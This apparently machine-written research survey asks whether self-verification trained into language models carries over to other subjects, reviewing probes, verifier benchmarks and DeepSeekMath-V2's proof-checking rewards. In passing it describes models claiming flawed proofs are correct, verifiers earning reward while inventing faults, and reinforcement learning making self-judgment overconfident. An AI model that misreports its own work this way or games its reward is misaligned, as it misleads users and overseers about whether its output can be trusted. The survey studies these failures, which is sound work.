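P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, and w and b are weights that the researchers fit on labelled examples. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a given activation lies.

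A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### A check that looks up the target

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of how a model checks its work in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 30 from 4, 6 and 9 (4 × 9 − 6). They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for the required format, so any checking it learned was a by-product of training it to generate answers. The model learned to write out one attempt after another and mark whether each worked.

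Lee and colleagues then looked at the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the 576 heads, they found 33 that drew on the target number when the model reached it. Switching off just three of these almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. Instead, it labelled the solution wrong and kept trying others.

This check compares the model's result with a constraint stated in the prompt, in this case a number. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification. They distinguish it from prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge, and only speculate that the two share some mechanisms. A model would need context-based verification to check the council's word limit and prior-based verification to check the traffic forecast.

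Similar heads already played this role before the training, so the reward seems to have refined an existing mechanism. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, switching off the corresponding heads usually only delayed the check. The model first labeled a correct solution as wrong and then corrected the label, which suggests that larger models have other ways of checking. Lee and colleagues could also make the small model report a solution it hadn't found by shifting its activations along the probe's direction.

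A check can be even shallower. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which small models detected planted arithmetic errors by matching digits, before later layers had finished the arithmetic. On a memo, such a check might catch a total that differs between two paragraphs, but it would otherwise be useless.

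### A verdict formed before the question

Kumaran and colleagues looked for an internal signal of uncertainty in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answered each question without showing any reasoning and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it its answer again and had it judge whether that answer was correct and give a second answer.

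The probe read the activation at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so this activation can't reflect the request to verify, which comes later. Yet the probe predicted the coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, it reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best predictor based on the model's outputs, such as its stated confidence.

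The model can also use this signal to reach its verdict. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the answer, the model lost nearly all its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only that activation did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

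These probes predict the model's verdict on its answer very well, but that verdict is a mediocre guide to whether the answer is right. Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers and more than two-thirds of its wrong ones. Its verdicts, scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.65. The model's stated confidence did better, at 0.74, as did the average probability it had assigned to the words of its answer, at 0.76.

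### Does the signal carry over?

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) to see whether the same signal appears in a different kind of task. Each item pairs two statements, and the model classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. "The museum reopened in May" neither implies nor contradicts "The museum has a new director", so that pair is neutral. The analysis covers only the 3,395 neutral cases, because the model hardly ever rejected its answers on the rest.

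They then applied each task's probe to the other task. In the last two rows of the table, the model has changed a wrong answer, and the probe predicts whether the new answer is right.

| What the probe predicts | Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | TriviaQA | 0.986 | 0.934 |
| The model's verdict | MNLI | 0.868 | 0.587 |
| Successful correction | TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.477 |
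| Successful correction | MNLI | 0.862 | 0.547 |

On TriviaQA, the MNLI probe kept 89% of the TriviaQA probe's advantage over chance (0.5). On MNLI, the TriviaQA probe kept only 24% of the MNLI probe's advantage. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe picked up a general signal, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features specific to trivia. That seems plausible, because a model's uncertainty about a trivia answer might come from having learned little about the subject, and that cue is much less useful in MNLI, where both statements are given.

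If trained checking behaves like these probes, the choice of source domain could matter a lot, and training on the domain with the strongest signal may not produce the skill that transfers best. But this comparison involves one model, two tasks and no verification training. The model's verdicts on MNLI were also poor. It approved 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would still reflect a weak check.

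Predictions of successful correction barely carried over in either direction. This makes sense if the ability to recognize a mistake is partly general, while the knowledge needed to fix it is specific to the subject. A model trained on algebra might flag the forecast in its bus memo as likely wrong without being able to correct it.

### Error signals that belong to one task

Probes for correctness itself give a more discouraging result. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven sets of questions, using the activations of three models with at most 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on the other general-knowledge sets, but those trained on biology or mathematics questions did not transfer to other sets.

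Training on more subjects didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six sets did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set, and a more elaborate probe did no better. The six-set probes had an average false acceptance rate of 34% on the unseen set and passed only 52% of the right answers. In a fifth of the runs, the false acceptance rate was 69% or higher. Setting the cutoff more cautiously lowered the average to 9%, but then the probe passed only 24% of the right answers.

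Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth", each tied to a kind of task. Part of their evidence is that probes for different tasks mostly point in very different directions, and that probes with similar directions transfer better. This evidence about direction is weaker than the transfer scores themselves. Similarity of direction explained only about a third of the variation in transfer. Kumaran and colleagues' two verdict probes also pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction), but one of them still scored 0.934 on the other's task.

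A probe's results can also depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on plain factual statements. In layers 4 to 10, they separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but got the negated versions backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes trained on the same statements in the middle layers handled the negations well. The model was given these statements and did not generate them, so the evidence about self-verification is indirect. Still, a failure at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks a general signal. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the last layer and at one three-quarters of the way through, which partly answers this objection.

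Earlier studies disagree less than they appear to, since transfer seems to increase with the similarity between tasks. In Azizian and colleagues' survey of this work, probes trained on facts about some subjects worked on facts about another, and probes of reasoning models transferred between similar datasets but failed when the kind of reasoning changed. Checking an equation and checking a policy memo are less similar than most of the task pairs in these studies.

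### Models trained with an answer key

Azizian and colleagues tested no models with specialised training in checking. Perhaps training with an answer key builds a more general signal. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint of this. Its method subtracts the activations at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, then averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 incorrect ones. It classifies a new solution as correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct solutions.

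This simple rule correctly judged 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o, which read the final written answers, correctly judged 58.6%. Liang and colleagues also compared two models trained by reinforcement learning with two trained by imitation. The rule helped select the best solutions only when it used activations from the models trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that models learn to recognize incorrect solutions through reinforcement learning, but not by imitating correct ones. However, the models also differed in other ways, and the 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a gap of 3.3 points in this comparison is a single problem.

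Liang and colleagues also tested beyond mathematics, on a collection of questions about physics, law, finance and the humanities. The verdicts were right 60.4% of the time for one model and 59.2% for another. However, they recomputed the two averages from labelled solutions to questions in the same collection, so the result is evidence that some signal of correctness exists in those subjects, but not that a signal learned in mathematics transfers to them. The signal also looks weak, because the smaller model's solutions appear to have been about 32% right and 68% wrong, and a checker that always answered "wrong" would have scored about 68%.

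In an experiment that does bear on transfer, Liang and colleagues used the same averages from mathematics to rank 64 solutions to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions outside mathematics. A majority vote among the 16 best-ranked solutions matched a vote among all 64 for one model and beat it by 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points for the other two. The top-ranked solution alone was more accurate than a random pick for two of the models and less accurate for the third (52.5% against 55.2%).

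Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, found more consistent transfer between more similar tasks. They trained a small network to rank a model's solutions using the model's activations at the end of each reasoning step. After training on school word problems or competition problems, the network ranked solutions to harder olympiad problems without retraining. At every model size they tried, it beat a much larger network that read only the text. Li and Zhu list as a limitation that they trained and tested only on mathematics.

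They also found that it matters where the network reads the signal. For a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, activations from the whole reasoning trace gave an AUROC of 0.672, while those from the final answer alone gave 0.884. A model may explore an idea while reasoning and later drop it, so doubt at that point is weak evidence about the final answer. A memo that weighs several options before recommending one could pose the same difficulty.

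### From the signal to the verdict

Even a general signal would help only if the model's verdict depended on it. Kumaran and colleagues could predict the verdict from activations at several later positions in the text, but restoring the activations at those positions had no effect on behaviour. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a similar result from Yuan and colleagues, who could predict correctness from a model's activations but couldn't reliably improve its answers by shifting the activations in the corresponding direction.

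Reinforcement learning might even widen the gap between how a model represents its errors internally and how it reports them. Kumaran and colleagues cite a study by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning made models overconfident when they judged their own answers, while imitation preserved their calibration. Liang and colleagues, however, found clearer internal separation in models trained by reinforcement learning. Different models and methods could explain the contrast, but the results are compatible, because a model's internal representation of its errors can become more distinct while its reports of them become less accurate.

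For the bus memo, reading the signal directly instead of relying on the model's verdict raises the problem of the diamond again, because researchers need labelled examples to fit a probe. If the labels come from algebra, the probe may not work on memos, as Azizian and colleagues' results suggest. Researchers could instead use labels from people who have read memos, but the probe would then detect whatever makes readers approve, and those readers may also have missed the assumption about passengers.

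## Does trained self-checking carry over to other subjects that have answers?

Suppose a model has been trained to check its own algebra. Chemistry questions also have an answer key, so a researcher can test whether the checking carries over by counting how many of its own wrong chemistry answers the model accepts before and after the algebra training. The same test isn't possible for career advice, which has no answer key.

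Self-checking learned in algebra is easier for a model to transfer to chemistry than to advice. Questions in algebra and chemistry mostly have one right answer, so a model that checks by solving again, or by testing an answer against stated conditions, could use the same procedure in both. Success in chemistry would not show that the skill extends to advice, where those procedures may be of little use, but failure would count against it, because a skill that doesn't transfer to a subject so similar to algebra probably won't transfer to a less similar one.

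### An early test with trivia questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models with up to 52 billion parameters could assess their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the answer and measured the probability it gave to "True". On trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and code, the largest model was right much more often on answers it rated above 50% than on its answers overall. But the probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt included examples from the task being tested. Without them, the ratings were mostly near 50%.

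Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to assess itself. It answered each trivia question 30 times and learned to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to be right. Because the prediction doesn't take any specific answer into account, it can't separate a good answer from a bad one to the same question. It is still a form of trained self-assessment, and the researchers tested it on subjects outside the training. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

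| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, code and story completion |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The part of the network that makes the forecast starts out untrained, so an AUROC of 0.5 is a fair starting point. On that assumption, trivia training raised the AUROC by 0.364 on trivia and 0.187 on Python functions, a transfer ratio of about 0.51. The ratio is 0.34 for school mathematics, 0.29 for story completion and 1.18 for arithmetic.

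A ratio above 1 is odd. One likely explanation is that hard sums are easy to spot because their numbers are longer. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn how hard a question is in general without learning anything about its own abilities. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. So some of the skill seems to be self-knowledge, though perhaps not much.

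The AUROC also doesn't show a practical failure, because it measures only whether the scores are in the right order. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to everything, so a user who kept the cutoff that worked for trivia would have rejected nearly all of the model's answers, both right and wrong.

Training on a wider range of subjects helped. Neither version trained on school mathematics problems, but the AUROC on them rose from 0.624 to 0.752 with the wider training, which did include arithmetic. Azizian and colleagues saw less benefit from training their probes on more subjects, possibly because the probes read the activations of an unchanged model. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model, which could have made the signal more general.

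### Solving carries over unevenly

Much of the later research on transfer measures whether a model's answers are correct rather than how well it judges them. This is indirect evidence about self-verification, but it matters for any model that checks an answer by solving the problem again, because that model will become a better checker in a new subject only if it also becomes a better solver there.

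*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points outside them. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30.12 points on code and lost 23.31 elsewhere, while a mathematics model gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 on everything else.

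Those 18 models differed in many ways besides their subjects, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy studied mathematics, another code, and the third a mix of knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but not in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects, however, improved performance in both mathematics and code.

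*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training tasks that a program can score, reports more encouraging results. A model trained on its games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks labelled "cognition". This doesn't really contradict Hu and colleagues, since games and algebra both have strict rules and might be as similar as mathematics and code. But the model did poorly at the games. If training barely improves performance in the source domain but clearly improves it in the target domain, the transfer ratio becomes huge and means very little. Perhaps the model learned to work more carefully or format its answers properly, rather than anything specific to the games.

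### What training on answers does to checking

*To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) comes closer to the question because it scores models on verdicts about their own work in several subjects. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 14 million examples, then used RLVR to train five specialists from it in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They also trained one model on all five subjects at once and built others by merging the specialists' weights. They rewarded only answers or completed tasks, not verdicts, so any change in checking was a by-product.

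Each model then judged its own work on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit. In one version the model saw only its final answer, and in the other it saw only the reasoning that led to that answer. The researchers told the model in the prompt not to solve the problem. They compared its verdicts with the truth to get a "judge score", which they don't define exactly but is presumably the percentage of verdicts that were right.

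The table averages the four benchmarks. The range for the merged model covers several ways of merging.

| Training | Answers right | Judge score, final answer shown | Judge score, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.5% | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.1% | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 63.0% | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 63.8% | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 67.3% | 77.4 | 79.0 |
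| Tool use | 62.0% | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Specialists merged by weight | 65–73% | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| All five subjects at once | 72.9% | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Every specialist scored higher at judging final answers than the model it started from. After training in mathematics, for instance, the score rose by 8.3 points on AIME and by 12.6 points on GPQA's science questions, a transfer ratio of about 1.5. These gains could, but need not, mean that checking skill carries over from one subject to others.

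But the answers also improved, by 15.8 points on GPQA, so a model that approved every answer would have seemed to improve at checking even more than this one did. The researchers also report a positive correlation (0.63) between answer quality and the judge score for final answers, but better answers alone could produce that correlation without any change in checking skill.

A simple correction is to ask how far a model gets from approving everything towards perfect verdicts:

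(s − a) / (100 − a)

where s is the judge score and a is the percentage of right answers. For final answers, the imitation-trained model gets 32% of the way. The specialists in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following get between 25% and 32%, so their training did nothing for this kind of checking, or did slight harm. The tool-use specialist gets 40%. The model trained on everything at once gets only 4%, which means that its verdicts were hardly better than automatic approval.

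The tool-use specialist is the most encouraging case. Its scores for judging its reasoning rose on all four benchmarks, although its training covered none of those subjects, and its answers had improved too little to explain the rise. The biggest increase was on IFEval, from 72.3 to 88.5. The researchers attribute the gains to tool use, which requires a model to look at what each tool returned before deciding what to do next. That is a reasonable guess, but a model that only became better at following the output format could also score higher, because the test counts any verdict the program can't read as a rejection. Each specialist was also trained only once, and the scores are reported without margins of error.

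The coding specialist, by contrast, became worse at judging its reasoning on every benchmark. Its score fell from 95.7 to 94.2 on code and from 91.8 to 82.9 on AIME. However, this model was never rewarded for its verdicts on code. Singh and colleagues did reward such verdicts, but the results described above come from code benchmarks, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

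The model trained on all five subjects got its worst score, 27.5, for judging its reasoning on IFEval. The researchers suggest that it approved a sound plan in its reasoning and missed that the final output hadn't followed the plan. The numbers don't fit this explanation well. About 93.5% of the model's IFEval outputs were right, so if the judge score is the percentage of right verdicts, wrongly approving bad outputs could account for at most 6.5 of the 72.5 points it lost. At least 66% of all its outputs would then be good ones that it rejected.

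The wording of the test may partly explain the collapse. The model has to judge whether the reasoning is "sufficient to support a correct final answer" and answer "insufficient" when in doubt, so it may reject three good bullet points because they show little reasoning. The mixed-subject model also trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for each specialist, so the length of training could matter as much as the mixture of subjects. Merging the specialists avoided the collapse, and the researchers recommend it where self-verification is important.

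So the variety that helped Kadavath and colleagues did not help here. The obvious difference is that Kadavath's team trained the model's self-assessment, whereas these researchers trained only its answers and task performance.

### A gain of 31 verdicts

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, report that a small model became better at judging answers after training on just 30 AIME problems without an answer key. In place of a key, their method has the model solve each problem eight times and treats the most common answer as right. The reward for a solution is

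R = 2g − 1 + 0.1b

where g is 1 if the solution reaches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The term b lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and favours solutions in which the model's uncertainty varies a lot overall but changes smoothly from one stretch to the next. It can therefore change the reward by at most 0.05.

Gwak and Ritter tested for transfer with 500 question-and-answer pairs from CriticBench, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model judged each answer five times. The answers were not the model's own, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-verification.

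| Training on the 30 problems | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 67.76% |
| Most common answer only | 66.76% |
| Most common answer, with b | 68.00% |
| Most common answer, with random numbers for b | 68.00% |
| Most common answer, with b shuffled among solutions | 67.52% |

Training with b had a reported gain of 1.24 points over training without it, or 31 of the 2,500 verdicts. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of 0.20 to 2.32 points, so the choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

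However, training on the most common answer had made the model a worse judge than it was before. The gain over the untrained model is 0.24 points, or six verdicts. Random numbers worked exactly as well as the real b, with an interval of −1.00 to 1.00 for the difference.

Random numbers can affect training because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight solutions earn the same reward. Even small, meaningless differences in reward restart learning, because GRPO scales them up to normal size. Shuffling b among the solutions is a more careful test because it keeps the same rewards but breaks their link to particular solutions. The real b beat the shuffled one by 12 verdicts, but Gwak and Ritter give no interval for that comparison.

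The 1.24-point difference between the two trained models may well be real, but it isn't evidence that training on mathematics made the model a better judge than it was before. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could easily be larger than six verdicts. In another version of the experiment, the same preference for certain solutions raised average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks by 3.12 points over the untrained model, but that version got 66.40% of its CriticBench verdicts right, less than the untrained model did.

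### Self-correction helps most where checking is easy

How well a checking skill carries over might depend more on the target domain than on the training. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked at differences between tasks by prompting five existing models, without further training, to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again.

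The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, where a model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking an assignment is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. Reviewing removed an average of 65.66% of the models' errors. It turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on the benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge.

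To see whether this pattern held more widely, the researchers had two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 reasoning tasks from 1 to 100 for how easy their answers are to verify. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from self-correction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean identical orderings). The table gives examples, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Rated verifiability | Change in accuracy, in points |
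|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 74 | +7.9 |
| Object counting | 70 | +10.1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 50 | +6.1 |
| Zebra puzzles | 36 | +16.2 |
| Sports questions | 17 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | −4.3 |

Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained the most despite a middling rating. They also had the highest rating for how much reasoning they require, and that rating also correlated with the gains (0.54). A second pass may help there simply because the model gets more time to think. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with spending the same effort on a fresh attempt, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from checking.

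The link with verifiability is also weaker for individual models. It was statistically significant for three of the five and nearly absent for Gemini 3 Pro (0.13). Asking language models how easy a task is to verify is somewhat circular, because they may give high ratings to the tasks that language models check well. The two raters mostly agreed, but they could share that bias.

The satisfiability results are also limited as evidence about transfer because the prompt explained how to check an assignment clause by clause. Following those instructions shows that a model can carry out a check somebody else designed, but a model that moved from checking algebra to a new subject would often have to work out for itself what to test.

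Models that review their answers can also change them unnecessarily. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another find certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models did slightly better with revision, so the problem may be specific to one model in one game.

All the tasks had answer keys, even movie recommendation, and the researchers left out long-form writing. Self-correction might be useless or harmful on essays, as the trend would predict if extended downwards, but the study has no data on this. It does suggest that a prompted, untrained model would be a better baseline for experiments on trained checking. If a simple prompt already makes an untrained model good at checking word sorting, we can learn little about the training from a trained model's success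 at it.

### What happens when people train

Psychologists have tried something closer to the missing experiment, with people. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports an attempt to train metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance. Participants made simple visual judgments and rated their confidence in each one, over hundreds of trials and several sessions. One group received feedback and money according to how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The control group received feedback on the visual judgments themselves. Only the group trained on confidence became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the improvement carried over to a memory test they hadn't trained for.

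The control group is a good feature of this design, and it corresponds to comparing verification training with generation training. Psychologists also have a standard way of keeping performance on the task separate from skill in judging it:

M = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well a person tells the two possible stimuli apart, and meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would explain how well their confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the decisions. If someone gets better at the visual task, both numbers should rise together and the ratio should stay the same. The judge scores in *To Mix or To Merge* are not corrected for skill at the underlying task in this way.

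Later work cast doubt on the result. *Metacognitive Improvement: Disentangling Adaptive Training From Experimental Confounds* (Rouy et al., 2022) pointed out that the first session carried no reward while the later ones did, so participants may just have taken the ratings more seriously once money was involved. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match the payment rule, so people could earn more by working out what the experimenters wanted. When Rouy and colleagues repeated the visual training with both problems fixed, they found moderate evidence that it had no effect. If the training doesn't work in the domain where people practise, its apparent transfer to memory is hard to believe.

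Both problems could arise with models. A model that has never produced verdicts in the required format will do badly on the first test. This may have happened to the untrained checkers in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which had to predict an exact score. Training such a model in algebra would then raise its verdict scores in chemistry, law and every other subject, because it had learned the format. Researchers could guard against this by letting the model practise the format before the first test. They could also train a comparison model on verdicts with random rewards, much as Gwak and Ritter did with their random numbers.

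Other studies test whether people who judge their own performance well on one task also do so on others, as they should if everyone had a single general ability to do this. Rouault and colleagues pooled such studies in a 2018 review and found that the ability correlated across different senses, but not between perception and memory. They warned that many of the studies may have been too small to detect a correlation. In 2020, Mazancieux and colleagues tested more people on four kinds of task and did find that the ability correlated across them. So there may well be a modest general component. That still wouldn't show that training self-judgment on one task improves it on another, because something like attentiveness could help a person on all the tasks.

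The comparison between people and models is limited. A participant rates a split-second visual judgment by how sure it feels, while a model may write a page of checking before its verdict. Training also changes a model's weights directly, and the model uses many of the same weights for every subject, so the effects on checking might spread much further than they do in people, for better or worse. The memory tests also had correct answers, since the experimenters knew which items they had shown. Even if Carpenter and colleagues' original result had held up, it wouldn't have shown whether practice at judging what you see makes you a better judge of your own essays.

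## Does checking final answers prepare a model to check its own proofs?

In the experiments described so far, a program or an experimenter could look up the right answer. Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check against an answer key, because a theorem can have many valid proofs with almost no sentences in common. To find out whether a model judged its own proof correctly, researchers need experts to read the proof, and they assume those experts will mostly agree.

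### A right answer with a bad proof

Suppose a contest asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive, with a proof. A model writes:

> The product of x and 1/x is 1, so they can't both be less than 1. Both are therefore at least 1, and their sum is at least 2. At x = 1 the sum is exactly 2, so the smallest value is 2.

The answer is right, but the second sentence is false, because 1/x is 0.5 when x is 2. The first sentence shows only that at least one of the two numbers is 1 or more. A valid proof would rewrite x + 1/x − 2 as (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative when x is positive.

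The usual ways of checking a final answer don't expose this mistake. A model that solves the problem again gets 2 and approves. A model that tries different values of x always gets a sum of 2 or more, because the conclusion is true. To find the mistake, a model has to test the step itself, for example by checking whether both numbers are at least 1 when x is 2.

Training on final answers rewards this habit only when a bad step leads to a wrong answer, and can otherwise punish it. In verification training with rule-based labels, the program would label this solution correct, so a model that rejected it because of the false step would lose the reward.

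### How often models accept bad proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report that models rewarded for final answers often accept invalid proofs, even when the logical flaws are obvious. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve its proof when given the verifier's criticisms, though it had failed to produce them itself. The researchers don't give a false acceptance rate for either observation.

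*Hard2Verify* allows an independent estimate. Its researchers collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps. A step failed if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a result without justifying it. The researchers then tested 29 models as verifiers. They report two averages of the share of good steps passed and the share of bad steps rejected: the ordinary mean B and the harmonic mean H. The two shares are therefore

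B ± √(B(B − H))

For Llama-3.3-70B, B is 54.28% and H is 18.37%, which gives shares of 98% and 10%. The formula doesn't determine which share is which. In the table, the larger is assumed to be the share of good steps passed, because the researchers found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step correct.

| Verifier | Good steps passed | Bad steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
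| o3 | 95% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

The assumption is less secure for the two strongest models. If it is wrong for GPT-5, that model passed only 6% of the bad steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The table is also mostly indirect evidence about self-verification, since the verifiers were mainly judging other models' solutions and would probably be more lenient with their own.

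DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that final-answer training may help a model check proofs. The model learned to reason largely through rewards for final answers, and it accepted 52% of the bad steps, while GPT-4.1 and Llama, which don't write a long reasoning trace first, accepted 86% and 90%. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the training. Even DeepSeek-R1 accepted too many bad steps to be much use to someone who needs a valid proof.

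Scoring individual steps doesn't solve the problem if the scores still depend on final answers. Process reward models score each step of a solution, but according to *Hard2Verify*, they measure only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer. The false step in the proof above could pass that test because it leads to the correct answer, 2. One process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* at finding the first error in a solution. ProcessBench is older and consists mostly of problems with a single answer. Its problems are also easier, which may explain part of the gap.

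In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on whole proofs. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the good proofs, and its reported scores imply that it also passed about 34% of the bad ones. The models they tested all passed nearly the same share of good proofs but varied widely in the share of bad proofs they rejected, so strong verifiers differ from weak ones mostly in how many errors they catch.

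Their results also weaken the assumption that experts agree. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that human graders had accepted but a model had rejected. They decided that GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of 20 cases and a minor one in another 9, and that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error in 8 of 10. They judged the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B to be mistaken in 18 of 20. Huang and colleagues were judging the output of their own method, so they had an interest in siding with the models. But if they are right, the human grades make strong verifiers look too strict. The grades could also hide some false acceptances, because when the grader and the model miss the same flaw, the model's verdict counts as correct.

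### Training on expert scores

Shao and colleagues got labels from experts because they couldn't get them from final answers. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly requiring proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0.

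They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and finish with a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

An expert would probably give the proof about x + 1/x a score of 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 gets a reward of 1, one that gives it 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it full marks gets no reward. The verifier's response must follow a set format to get any reward.

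The verifier can earn the full reward even if it misidentifies the proof's flaw. For example, it could correctly score the proof 0 but explain that the proof "forgets the case x = 0", which isn't a fault because the problem says x is positive. That explanation wouldn't help a user repair the proof.

Meta-verification closes part of the loophole. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The verifier now loses reward for inventing a fault, even when its score is right.

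After this training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more accurate.

### Rewarding a model for admitting a bad proof

The verifier judges other proofs, so Shao and colleagues still had to teach the proof-writing model to judge its own. They started from the trained verifier and had it write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

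R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the reward for the self-assessment, is a measure of how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification grade for the written analysis. The table shows the total reward when that analysis gets full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
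| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof does better to admit it than to claim it has one, and better still to fix the faults it has found before answering. The prompt encourages the same behavior with instructions that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct and that admitting unresolved problems is acceptable.

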